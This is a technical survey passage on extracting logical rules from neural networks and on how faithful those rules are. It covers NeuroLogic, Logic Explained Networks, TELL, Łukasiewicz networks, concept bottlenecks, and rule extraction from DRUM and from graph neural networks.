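NeuroLogic, which Geng and colleagues introduced in January 2025, works backwards from a chosen layer, one class at a time. It does not produce exact rules or follow every layer.

1. It finds neurons in that layer that are active for at least 95% of the class's examples and are specific to the class.
2. It selects the neurons in the layer before that contribute most to them.
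3. It gives each selected neuron a cutoff that best separates the class from all others. "This neuron is above its cutoff" becomes a predicate.
4. It runs the class's examples through the network, records every combination of true and false predicates that occurs, and joins these combinations with "or".

On the iris dataset, which has 150 flowers from three species, some merging leaves three rules, one per species. They make the same predictions as the network, in the same numbers for each species. Translating the predicates into measurements of the flowers gives rules such as "if the petal is shorter than a certain length, the flower is setosa". The translated rules are 95.83% accurate, compared with 96.67% for a decision tree trained directly.

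The lists grow quickly after that. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, NeuroLogic needs an average of 1,636.5 conjunctions per digit. The rules are right on 89.38% of test images and the network on 97.64%. For ResNet-50, a large image classifier from the mid-2010s, NeuroLogic uses 236 conjunctions for each of about 1,000 classes, and the rules reach 71.27% accuracy against the network's 76.13%. Part of the gap on digits arises because the rule model gives no answer when an image matches the rules for more than one digit. Geng and colleagues consider this safer, and it may be in practice, but the rules are supposed to describe the network, which always gives an answer.

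Step 4 collects combinations from examples, so sharing a combination does not guarantee that a new image belongs to the class or that the network would put it there. Each ResNet class has 15 predicates, which allow 32,768 combinations, and its list omits nearly all of them.

The predicates also need names. For ResNet, the researchers hid the part of an image where a neuron responded most, checked whether the predicate became false, and looked for what the hidden parts had in common across images. This is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than a correlation would. Naming a predicate still takes human judgement. For example, one neuron responded to the windows and doors of churches and to the windscreens of garbage trucks.

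One example is the rule "nose and ears and legs, so English springer", which reportedly describes all 892 images of that breed. A beagle also has a nose, ears and legs. The count is evidence of the rule's coverage but not its soundness, because it doesn't show whether other dogs fail the rule. If the rule does exclude beagles, it's because the neurons respond to something more specific than the words describe.

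NeuroLogic supports a stronger claim about the network's computation than TREPAN does, because its predicates are values that the network uses. For ResNet, however, the claim covers only the last step, from the final hidden values to the class, and not how the network recognises a feature such as a nose.

### Rebuilding a network from its rules

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train a network on medical data, fit a decision tree to its answers, and convert the tree's paths into rules (*From MLPs to Logic*, workshop paper, July 2026). They then remove rules that seem unnecessary and compile the rest into a new network whose layers carry them out.

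| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 94% accuracy | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| After removing the three rules that did most harm together | 11 rules, 92% | 28 rules, 73% |
| Rules with the highest Shapley scores | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

To find the harmful rules for breast cancer, the researchers removed each rule, pair and trio of the 14 in turn and rebuilt the network each time, 469 times in all. Shapley scores, used earlier to divide a model's output among its features, here divide it among the rules. The two methods give conflicting results for individual rules. In the diabetes model, removing rule 12 slightly improved accuracy, yet rule 12 has the highest Shapley score of any rule for predicting diabetes. The two methods' selections, one with rule 12 and one without, are both 73% accurate.

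Accuracy measures agreement with the patients' diagnoses, so the rise from 89% to 92% doesn't show that the rules explain the original network better. A rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes lowers accuracy. Alsowail and colleagues report no value for fidelity, and it can't be calculated from accuracy. If there are two possible answers, two models that are right on 77% and 73% of the same patients could agree on anywhere from 50% to 96% of them.

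In some places the paper describes the translation from network to rules as exact, but it also explains, correctly, that the tree is an approximation of the network and that only the step from tree to rules is exact. Once the rules are compiled into a rebuilt network, that network computes its decisions from them, so a hospital that used it could treat the four breast-cancer rules as a full account of its decisions. The rules would still only approximate the original network, which reached 94%.

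## Can a network be built so that its formulas can be read off?

Researchers can train a network under constraints from the start so that it comes with a formula, instead of rebuilding a network from an approximate tree. They usually call such networks "explainable by design", in contrast to post-hoc methods. But some of these designs still derive the formula from the network's answers, so the formula can differ from the network.

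### A truth table over named concepts

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) train networks whose inputs are named concepts, such as "has a hooked bill", each scored from 0 to 1. In a table of patient data, the features can serve as concepts. For photographs, a separate network first turns the pixels into concept scores. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck because the final network receives information about the photograph only through the concepts.

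The formula comes from a truth table.

1. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights shrinks many of them towards zero, and pruning removes the least important connections or concepts.
2. After training, the researchers run the data through the network and round every concept score and every output to 0 or 1, with the cut-off at 0.5.
3. They write the results as rows of a table, with columns only for the concepts that survived.
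4. They turn each row with output 1 into a conjunction and join the conjunctions with "or".

For example, a network trained on "exclusive or" outputs 1 for the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). These inputs round to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the formula is "(not p and q) or (p and not q)", which is correct for "exclusive or".

The paper describes three versions of the network. The ψ network allows each neuron only a few inputs, usually two to nine, so that every neuron gets its own formula. The μ network removes unimportant concepts at the input and leaves the rest alone. The ReLU network keeps all its connections and ignores the less important concepts only when someone extracts a formula.

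Ciravegna and colleagues write that the formulas of such a network will match its predictions perfectly, but in their experiments the match ranged from 52% to 99.9%. One reason is that inputs can be scores between 0 and 1, which are rounded for the formula but not for the network. Suppose an applicant to the loan neuron scores 0 for collateral, 0.9 for income and 0.9 for a clean record. The sum 2a + b + c is 1.8, so the neuron refuses the loan. Her scores round to (0, 1, 1), so the formula "a or (b and c)" approves it. Another applicant, with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, reaches a sum of 2.0 and gets the loan, but his scores round to (0, 0, 1), which the formula refuses.

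The table also has rows only for combinations that occur in the data. Ciravegna and colleagues state their formulas for every combination, but say they assume the formulas also hold for unseen ones. To keep formulas short, they suggest joining only the most frequent rows.

The ψ network is the worst case. It classifies images of handwritten digits as even or odd with 99.8% accuracy. One of its formulas for "even" has six clauses, which reduce to "six or zero" because each image shows only one digit. The formula leaves out 2, 4 and 8, so it would be right on about 70% of images if all digits were equally common. A μ network trained on the same task gave the correct formula, "not one and not three and not five and not seven and not nine".

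### Letting the network choose its concepts

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, replace the pruning with a first layer that makes the concepts compete. Each output class has its own copy of the layer. For each concept j, the layer adds up the absolute sizes of the weights leaving it, which gives a score γⱼ. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1:

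αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(γₗ/τ), summed over all concepts l.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the concepts compete for shares. The layer divides every share by the largest one to give each concept a relevance between 0 and 1, then multiplies the concept's score by its relevance. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is zero if one concept has the whole share and highest if all concepts have equal shares, so a larger λ pushes the network to rely on fewer concepts.

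The truth table then keeps only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, but the network still receives the others at reduced strength. Suppose a layer has a single neuron with the loan neuron's weights, 2, 1 and 1, and τ is 1. Collateral then has relevance 1, while income and record each have relevance exp(−1), or about 0.37. If the neuron approves when its weighted sum is at least 0.7, it still computes "a or (b and c)", since income and record together contribute 0.74. But the truth table has a column only for collateral. All applicants without collateral share one row, although the network approves some and refuses others, so no formula using only collateral can match the network.

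The entropy penalty works against this by pushing relevances towards 0 or 1, but doesn't guarantee that they get there. The last step is another source of mismatch. Barbiero and colleagues add conjunctions to a formula, most common first, as long as this improves its accuracy on held-out data. This criterion doesn't favour keeping a conjunction that describes one of the network's mistakes.

The two papers used the same four datasets: survival in intensive care, whether a country is an electoral democracy, odd and even digits, and bird species.

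| Dataset | Accuracy: μ network | Accuracy: entropy network | Fidelity: ψ | Fidelity: ReLU | Fidelity: μ | Fidelity: entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 80.0% | 79.1% | 51.6% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| Democracy | 90.4% | 94.5% | 69.7% | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| Digits | 99.8% | 99.8% | 65.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Birds | 92.2% | 93.0% | 77.3% | 89.3% | 95.2% | 99.9% |

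The constraints barely reduced accuracy. An ordinary neural network scored 77.8%, 94.5%, 99.7% and 93.1% on these tasks, about the same as the entropy network. Decision trees did clearly worse on the democracy and bird tasks, but the researchers had limited the trees' depth to keep their rules short.

The formulas from μ networks were also fairly short, averaging between 9 and 16 terms on three of the datasets, compared with 30 to 67 for the trees. On the digits they averaged 80 terms, compared with 48 for the trees. Barbiero and colleagues report that the entropy network's formulas are also far more concise than those of trees, and they treat about nine terms as the most a layperson can handle.

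Fidelity is high on birds and digits, but on the hospital data, where a wrong explanation would do the most harm, the entropy network and its formula disagree about roughly one patient in five. The hospital formulas are also unstable. When the researchers retrained the network on different parts of the hospital data, their measure of how often the same concepts reappeared in its formulas was only 29%. A doctor therefore shouldn't read such a formula as a finding about patients.

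### Rules from the weights of a constrained layer

In *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024) object that a truth table built after training isn't guaranteed to agree with the network. Their layer, TELL, avoids the table by restricting the weights. It takes inputs of 0 or 1, has no negative weights, and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum plus a bias is above zero. Changing an input from 0 to 1 can therefore never change a "yes" to a "no".

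Alessio Ragno, one of the designers, works through a layer with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5 in an article on AIhub's *TELL* (2025). The output turns on when the inputs that are on contribute more than 2.5 in total. The first input does this alone, and the other two do it only together, so the rule is "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", which is the loan rule with different numbers.

The extraction program sorts the weights from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total passes the threshold. It records that set, backs up, and tries the next combination. The layer also receives a second copy of each input with 0 and 1 exchanged, so that rules can include "not". The search closely resembles Towell and Shavlik's SUBSET from the 1990s, but TELL has no hidden layers to combine and nothing to round, so the rule agrees with the layer on every yes-or-no input. Ragno and colleagues report accuracy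 similar to that of Logic Explained Networks and better agreement between rule and model. They also add a component that learns a cut-off for each real-valued input, which gives predicates such as "the score for a yellow head is above 0.6".

TELL's search takes exponential time in the worst case, although the researchers found it fast enough in practice because training drives many weights towards zero. The rules can still be far too long to read, as with the earlier neuron that has 20 equal weights.

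A single layer also can't compute "exclusive or", Ciravegna and colleagues' example. The weighted sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the first two sums are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too. Stacking layers would solve this, but the second layer would receive graded values instead of zeros and ones unless something rounded them first.

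In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno later used TELL to approximate a graph network's decisions. The rule is exact for the TELL layer, but it describes the graph network only as accurately as that layer approximates it.

### Neurons that are logical connectives

Rounding causes trouble because ordinary logic has only two truth values while neurons use all the numbers in between. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, has degrees of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true):

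- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

If x is 0.9 and y is 0.8, then "x and y" is 0.7. With only zeros and ones, the definitions give ordinary logic.

A neuron that adds its inputs, subtracts 1, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 computes this "and". More generally, take a clipped neuron whose only weights are p weights of +1 and n weights of −1. With a bias of 1 − p it computes the "and" of its inputs, and with a bias of n it computes their "or". In both cases, "not" is applied first to each input with a negative weight. If every neuron in a network has one of these forms, the network computes the formula given by its weights and biases, for graded inputs as well as for zeros and ones. The second loan network is nearly an example. Its hidden neuron can be clip(b + c − 1) and its output clip(a + hidden), which compute "b and c" and "a or hidden".

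Integer weights aren't enough to make every neuron a simple "and" or "or", though. The neuron clip(x + y + z − 1) has three weights of +1, so it would need a bias of −2 to be "and" or 0 to be "or". On zeros and ones, it computes "at least two of the three". *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, September 2026) handles such cases by splitting the neuron into a tree of two-input neurons. Here the split gives either "z or (x and y)" or "z and (x or y)", possibly with the variables swapped. Each is wrong on one of the eight inputs. The procedure keeps the candidate with the smallest average error and reports the match as exp(−error), which here is exp(−1/8), or about 0.88. The formula is only approximate because of the splitting procedure, since a 1951 theorem by Robert McNaughton guarantees that some Łukasiewicz formula matches the neuron exactly.

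Leandro's main new result is about deeper networks with skip connections, which many modern networks have. A skip connection adds a layer's input, h, to its output, F. The neuron that adds them gives each a weight of +1, so it computes "F and h" if its bias is −1 and "F or h" if its bias is 0. This holds whatever the layer has learned. But the theorem doesn't supply a formula for F, which a reader still needs to understand what the neuron computes.

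Training must also push the weights to whole numbers. Leandro compared three ways of doing this, running each ten times on each of six public datasets. Two always ended with whole-number weights but generally needed the approximate splitting afterwards. The third, a second-order solver called Levenberg–Marquardt, reached whole numbers in all ten trials on one dataset and in none on another. Average accuracies ranged from 47% to 71%. Even on artificial data generated from known formulas, the solver recovered one formula exactly in one trial out of ten and another in five out of ten.

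Only one formula from the six datasets was exact throughout. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying cartoon robots, and it reads "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where the two names presumably stand for "octagonal body" and "blue jacket". It is 97.2% accurate, while the average over the ten trials was 71.4%. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data, but the formula seems to have missed half of the rule. In the standard definition of the problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. Exactly 12 of the 432 possible robots (2.8%) qualify only because of the second condition, which matches the formula's error rate. The formula can still describe the network exactly if the network missed that condition too.

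The paper's most practical example is a five-feature formula for heart disease with a reported accuracy of 85%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table, where the method that produced the formula has an accuracy of 60.0% in all ten trials. Until someone explains the difference, the formula is better treated as an illustration.

Łukasiewicz formulas can also mislead readers who expect everyday logic. The conjunction of ten conditions that are each 0.9 true has a truth value of 0, because each condition subtracts 0.1 from a starting value of 1. A doctor who reads "and" between ten nearly satisfied conditions would probably expect a higher value.

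### A new rule for each input

A single formula for a whole class may be too rigid for complicated data. In 2023 Barbiero and other researchers introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, in which a network produces a separate rule for each input. The network determines which concepts matter for that input and whether the rule requires each of them to be true or false. These conditions form a conjunction, which a fixed logical step evaluates on the concept scores. For example, the rule might be "if collateral, approve" for one applicant and "if income and record, approve" for another.

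Anyone can check the second step by hand. The first step is an ordinary neural network, and its inputs are lists of numbers that carry more information about each concept than whether it is true or false. Suppose two applicants both have a steady income and a clean record but no collateral. The network could produce "if income and record, approve" for the first and "if collateral, approve" for the second. The logical step would then correctly approve the first and refuse the second. Both applicants would get an accurate account of how their rule was applied, but neither would learn why their rules differed, which a lawyer investigating discrimination would want to know.

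A 2024 successor, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, narrows this gap. It learns a fixed set of rules during training, and the network only selects one for each input, so an auditor can read all the rules in advance. If the only rules for approval are "collateral" and "income and record", nobody who fails both can get a loan, whichever rule the network selects. The auditor still can't tell whether everyone with collateral will get a loan, because the network might select the other rule for some of them.

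### Do the concepts mean what their names suggest?

All these designs, including the exact ones, rely on a concept called "steady income" actually representing steady income. In a concept bottleneck, a network computes the concept's value, and this computation can go wrong in two ways that the formula doesn't show.

The first is concept leakage, where a concept score carries information about the output beyond whether the concept is true. With C for the true concept values, Ĉ for the network's scores and Y for the output, this means I(Y; Ĉ | C) > 0. Suppose two applicants both have a steady income, but the concept network gives 0.9 to people from one neighbourhood and 0.7 to people from another. A decision network that requires 0.8 will treat them differently. Both scores round to 1, so the truth table lists both applicants as having a steady income and doesn't show the effect of neighbourhood.

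Leakage can also inflate a model's accuracy. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that once researchers control for leakage, concept bottlenecks often do significantly worse than the black boxes they are meant to replace.

The second failure is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model reaches the right outputs through concepts that don't mean what they should. Suppose the bank fixes the rule "a or (b and c)" and trains the concept network only on final decisions. The network can swap income and record, as in the earlier example of the officer with the wrong labels. It can also set "collateral" to 1 for everyone who deserves approval and leave the other two values at 0. The rule then gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant, but the income and record values are each wrong for four of them.

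Shortcuts are plentiful when the task provides little information about the concepts. If a network learns ten digit concepts only from whether each image is odd or even, it can match the ten names to the ten digits in 14,400 ways without error on the task (5! for the even digits times 5! for the odd ones), and only one is correct. A more informative task removes some of these shortcuts, but not always all. A network trained to add pairs of digits, but only on the examples 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2, and 4 as 3 and still get both sums right. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data rules this out.

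The most direct remedy is to train the concept network on labels for the concepts themselves. Ciravegna and colleagues did this for digits, so the meaning of "six" in their formulas doesn't depend on parity alone. But labels take a lot of work to produce, and they can be unreliable. The bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and wing colour, and many of them are noisy. The researchers reduced the noise by marking an attribute as present for a species if at least half of that species' photographs had it. An albatross facing away from the camera is therefore labelled as having a visible hooked bill. The concept network learns something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has a hooked bill", and a rule that identifies species from such concepts is partly circular.

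De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from a network that already performs the task. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large set. A language model that can process images names these features and marks which ones appear in a selection of images. They then train a concept bottleneck on those labels. According to MIT News, they allow only five concepts per prediction, partly to stop the model from using unknown or unwanted ones. They report that their models consistently outperform earlier concept bottlenecks limited to the same number of concepts.

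The limit keeps explanations short and leaves less room for leakage, but it can't remove it. Five graded scores can still carry extra information, and so can the choice of concepts, since there are about 75 million ways to pick five from a hundred. The names also depend on the language model's judgement. After the retraining, a concept stands for whatever the language model labelled, which may differ from what the original feature responded to. The finished model's explanations therefore describe that model, not the network that supplied the features. Some features may not be worth naming. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) first discards autoencoder features that people can't interpret or use to steer the model, then adds concepts chosen by people to fill the gaps.

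## When is a rule extracted from a graph model guaranteed to hold?

Models of knowledge graphs avoid the naming problem of concept bottlenecks, because the people who record the data also name the predicates. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about objects, such as "Ann is a parent of Ben". Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts. They usually describe such a model with Datalog rules, like the grandparent rule:

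parent(x, z) and parent(z, y) → grandparent(x, y)

A program applies a rule by finding objects to replace the variables so that every fact in the body is in the dataset, then adding the fact in the head. One match is enough to add that fact. If the body contains no "not", adding facts to the dataset never removes a conclusion. Trained models often lack both properties, so they may need several matches before they predict a fact, and a new fact may cancel a prediction.

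A sound rule must hold on every possible dataset, including datasets about people who weren't in the training data. There are infinitely many such datasets, so researchers can't establish soundness by testing and have to prove it from the model's weights.

### Weighted chains of relations

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, a model that learns which chains of relations predict a fact. It represents each relation as a table of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every object. Multiplying two tables counts the paths from one object to another through those two relations. If Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, and both have been diagnosed with flu, the product of "contact" and "diagnosed" has a 2 in Alice's row and the flu column.

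The model doesn't pick one relation for each step. It uses a weighted sum of all the tables, and training adjusts the weights. For chains of two steps, the basic form is

score(x, y) = entry (x, y) of (Σ aₖMₖ)(Σ bₖMₖ),

where Mₖ is the table for relation k, and aₖ and bₖ are its weights in the first and second step. The model predicts a fact if its score exceeds a threshold. (Neural-LP also mixes in the results of earlier steps, as *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) explains, so that it can learn chains of different lengths.)

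Multiplying out the brackets gives a term for every possible chain, and each term corresponds to a rule. If "contact" has weight 0.6 in the first step and "diagnosed" has weight 0.5 in the second, their chain has weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The extracted rule is "contact(x, z) and diagnosed(z, y) → diagnosed(x, y)", with a confidence of 0.3.

One set of weights per step is too few to keep separate rules apart. Suppose a model should learn that the brother of a parent is an uncle, and so is the husband of an aunt. It gives "brother" 0.6 and "husband" 0.4 in the first step, and "parent" 0.6 and "aunt" 0.4 in the second. The confidences are then:

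- brother of a parent: 0.36
- brother of an aunt: 0.24
- husband of a parent: 0.24
- husband of an aunt: 0.16

The brother of an aunt may be the child's father, and the husband of a parent usually is the father, yet both wrong rules rank above a correct one. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved in *DRUM* that a model of this form cannot avoid such wrong rules when it learns two rules that share no relations. Their model, DRUM, adds up several products of this kind, each with its own weights, so one can represent "brother of a parent" and another "husband of an aunt". With enough products, it can represent any set of rules without extra ones, although training is not guaranteed to find the right weights.

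Sadeghian and colleagues then asked two computer science students to read each system's rules about families, sorted by confidence, and mark the first one that seemed wrong. The students didn't know which system produced which list. DRUM gave 5 correct rules for "father" before the first error, 10 for "sister" and 6 for "uncle", compared with 2, 3 and 6 for Neural-LP. With two readers and three relations, this is modest evidence that DRUM's rules are better. Some are still doubtful. For example, one of DRUM's top three rules for "brother" applies to any two nephews of the same person, who may be cousins.

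The students judged whether the rules were true of families, not whether the model obeyed them.

### When one path is not enough

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the flu rule has a confidence of 0.3. If Alice has one contact with flu, her score is 0.3 and the model predicts nothing. If she has two, her score is 0.6 and the model predicts flu. The plain rule predicts flu in both cases, so it is unsound. But deleting it leaves the prediction from two contacts unexplained.

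*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) shows that rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete. It also modifies the model so that its rules are always sound and complete, and reports comparable performance on several benchmarks. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to DRUM. It defines a set of rules as faithful if, on every dataset, the rules derive exactly the facts that the model predicts.

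One way to get sound rules from DRUM is to keep only those whose confidence exceeds the prediction threshold. A single match is then enough for the prediction, and other paths can't undo it because DRUM has no negative weights. But Wang and colleagues found that these rules derived less than 7% of the facts the models predicted on 12 benchmarks, and in a few cases none.

They also proved that for some DRUM models no ordinary Datalog program is faithful, because Datalog can't count. A rule that asks for two contacts, z₁ and z₂, doesn't help, since Bob can fill both places. The remedy is to add an inequality:

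contact(x, z₁) and diagnosed(z₁, y) and contact(x, z₂) and diagnosed(z₂, y) and z₁ ≠ z₂ → diagnosed(x, y)

A chain with weight w needs at most ⌊threshold/w⌋ + 1 matches to guarantee the prediction. With a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 0.3, that is ⌊0.5/0.3⌋ + 1 = 2. The algorithm never has to count more matches than that, so a finite set of rules is enough. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting rules are faithful for every DRUM model.

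The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation because different chains can also add up. One contact with flu and one housemate with flu might together reach the threshold, so the algorithm has to consider every combination of counts. The family data have 12 relations, each of which can run in either direction, so there are 24 one-step chains and 576 two-step chains. If each two-step chain can count zero, one or two times, there are about 10²⁸² combinations for each relation that can appear in a rule's head.

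Wang and colleagues offer two methods that need less computation. For each fact the model predicts on a particular dataset, the first method turns all the supporting paths into one rule. These rules are sound on every dataset but complete only on that one. The second method changes the model to a variant called MMDRUM, which takes the largest score instead of adding scores, so Alice's two contacts give 0.3 instead of 0.6. The plain rules above the threshold are then faithful. On the benchmarks, each method took less than three minutes.

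MMDRUM can't combine two separate conditions on the same pair, as in "if x was born in y and x lives in y, then x is a citizen of y". The effect on performance varied widely. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within two points of DRUM's on seven of 13 datasets and nearly four points higher on the family data. It was 6 to 14 points lower on four datasets about word meanings, and on one dataset of facts from the web it was 31.9, compared with 85.4 for DRUM.

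Under one of MMDRUM's top rules for families, a brother's brother is also a brother, which isn't always true. If the data record that Tom is Jim's brother and Jim is Tom's, the rule implies that Tom is his own brother. Since the rules are faithful, the model must predict this too.

"Faithful" here concerns only the model's outputs. A model with a chain weight of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 has the same faithful rule about two contacts as the model with a weight of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. Neither model scores each chain separately, because both multiply whole sums of tables, and individual chains appear only when somebody expands the product. The guarantee is still much stronger than high fidelity on a test set, since it covers every dataset.

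More expressive rule learners have the same gap between model and rules. In *GLIDR*, Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) learn rules with branches and cycles as well as chains. They acknowledge that the trained model generally need not match any particular rule, and that extracting one usually reduces performance somewhat.

### Graph networks that add up their neighbours

Graph neural networks can use more of a graph than a chain of relations. Every object starts with a list of numbers, called channels, that record the facts about it. Each layer updates an object's channels using their current values and those of its neighbours, with separate weights for each relation. In the last layer, each channel stands for a predicate, and the network predicts that the predicate holds for the object if the channel's value reaches a threshold. Researchers add nodes that stand for pairs of objects so that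 the network can predict relations.

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, study networks that add up the neighbours' values and may have negative weights. They classify each output channel by how its value changes when someone adds facts to the dataset. The value of an increasing channel never falls. This is true if it depends on the input only through non-negative weights, and also if a negative weight applies to a value that can never rise.

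For an increasing channel, a computer can prove that a rule is sound with a few small tests. It runs the network on a dataset that contains only the facts in the rule's body, then repeats this for each way the same object could fill several places in the rule. If the network predicts the head every time, the rule is sound on all datasets, because any larger dataset that satisfies the body only adds facts, and added facts can't lower the channel's value.

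An unbounded channel has no sound rules at all. Suppose a bank's network computes

5 × (has collateral) − 0.1 × (number of defaulters at the same address)

and approves if the result is at least 1. On a dataset with one applicant who has collateral, "if collateral, approve" holds with a value of 5. Add 41 defaulters at her address and the value falls to 0.9, so the rule fails. A longer body doesn't help. Its conditions contribute a fixed amount, and enough defaulters can outweigh any fixed amount without making the body false. In deeper networks the negative influence may pass through intermediate objects, but the proof works the same way.

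To find unbounded channels, Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 patterns of neighbours and relations and checked whether any of them pushed a channel down in this way, since one such pattern proves that the channel is unbounded. Every output channel of every network they trained in the standard way was unbounded, so none of these networks had a single sound Datalog rule. This was true even on datasets where they had generated most of the correct answers with simple rules of the form "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)", including one where the network was 99.66% accurate.

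Under the proof's definition, a rule is unsound if any possible dataset breaks it, even an unlikely one in which 41 defaulters share an address. A bank might accept a rule that holds for up to ten defaulters, and Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. Their title is also broader than their result, because the proof doesn't cover relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs) that divide each sum by the number of neighbours. If the bank's network averaged over the people at an address, the defaulters could subtract at most 0.1 in total, and "if collateral, approve" would be sound.

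### What clamping the weights costs

The simplest remedy is to set negative weights to zero after each training step, which makes every channel safe to test. Morris and colleagues also tried a milder remedy, in which they set the smallest weights, positive or negative, to zero after each pass through the data until more than a chosen share of the output channels could no longer fall. The table gives results for a dataset they generated with both ordinary rules and rules containing "not", and for NELL, a standard benchmark.

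| Training | Mixed data: accuracy | Mixed data: generating rules found sound | Mixed data: sound one-condition rules | NELL: accuracy | NELL: sound one-condition rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 89.0% | 0% | 0 | 60.4% | 0 |
| Over 0% of channels | 79.5% | 0% | 5 | 61.2% | 0 |
| Over 25% of channels | 71.1% | 8% | 10 | 67.4% | 6 |
| Over 50% of channels | 69.6% | 30% | 36 | 71.5% | 9 |
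| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% | 31 | 91.9% | 26 |

The percentages of generating rules cover only rules without "not". On the mixed data, requiring soundness lowers accuracy by up to 22 points, because a network without negative weights can't learn that a fact rules something out. On NELL, accuracy rises, but the researchers had few usable examples for choosing the threshold. Another measure, which needs no fixed threshold, fell from 0.080 to 0.074 on the validation data.

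Morris and colleagues also report thousands of sound rules with two conditions, including 3,042 for the last row of the mixed data. These counts are less impressive than they look, because each row of the mixed data has about 100 two-condition rules for every one-condition rule, as we would expect if nearly all the two-condition rules were sound one-condition rules with a superfluous condition added.

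When only rules without "not" generated the data, removing negative weights usually improved accuracy. On the dataset where the unrestricted network scored 99.66%, the network without negative weights scored 99.67%, and 98% of the generating rules were sound for it. So two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in whether the rules behind the data hold for them.

Tena Cucala (2024) describes a restricted family of graph networks for which an algorithm can extract an equivalent Datalog program, rather than only check candidate rules. A standard Datalog engine can then produce a step-by-step proof of each predicted fact.

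### Graph networks that average

Many graph networks average their neighbours' values instead of adding them up. Morris and Horrocks studied such networks with only non-negative weights. Even then, a new fact can cancel a prediction, because a new neighbour can lower the average. One such network predicts that an object has a property exactly when at least half of its neighbours have it. First-order logic, which includes Datalog, can't express "at least half", so no set of first-order rules is equivalent to this network.

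Some sound rules exist. Morris and Horrocks proved that, among the sound rules that adding facts can't overturn, a broad class reduces to a very simple form. The body of such a rule can contain conditions on the object's own properties and on whether it has any link of a given kind, but it can't usefully restrict the object at the other end of the link.

The reason is that averaging dilutes the effect of any one guarantor. Suppose the rule "if x has a guarantor who owns a home, approve" is sound, and an applicant has one guarantor who owns a home and a million with no recorded properties. The rule still applies, so the network must approve, even though the average is almost the same as if nobody owned a home. Because the network's output changes continuously with the average, and a score exactly at the threshold counts as approval, the network must also approve an applicant whose only guarantor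 has no recorded properties. The shorter rule "if x has a guarantor, approve" is therefore also sound, which makes the original rule redundant.

The limit is stricter for predicted relations, where every sound rule of this class reduces to one whose conditions concern the same two objects in the same order, such as "if R(x, y) and S(x, y), then T(x, y)". The grandparent rule goes through a third person, so it can be sound only if the network predicts "grandparent" whatever the data contain about the pair. The same restriction applies to "if R(x, y), then R(y, x)", which reverses the order. On a dataset generated with rules of that form, the averaging networks reached 100% accuracy but had 0.4 sound rules on average. In the 2024 experiments, networks that sum over neighbours, also with non-negative weights, reached 100% on the corresponding dataset, and all the generating rules were sound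 for them.

Restricting the weights to non-negative values reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 91.5% on LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, and from 86.2% to 71.6% on data generated partly using logical "not". Accuracy rose on the other five datasets, with the largest gain on NELL, from 75.2% to 93.4%.

Morris and Horrocks can also construct a sound rule for any single prediction by describing the object's surroundings and capping the number of links. For example, a rule that requires "exactly two guarantors, one of whom owns a home" no longer applies if there is a third guarantor, so extra guarantors can't make it unsound. These rules are long, averaging 25 conditions on LUBM. But one of the simple rules was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

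Some of the simple rules are clearly false. On average, the networks had 2 sound rules with an empty body on LUBM and 29 on FB237v1, a benchmark of general facts. A rule with an empty body has no conditions, so it applies to everything. One of these rules classifies every object in a university, including professors, as a publication.

Such a rule is useful because it is sound. With a proof, an auditor knows that the network will label any professor as a publication, on any dataset, even though it was 91.5% accurate on the test set. If the extraction method had no such guarantee, the rule might instead reflect a fault in the method.

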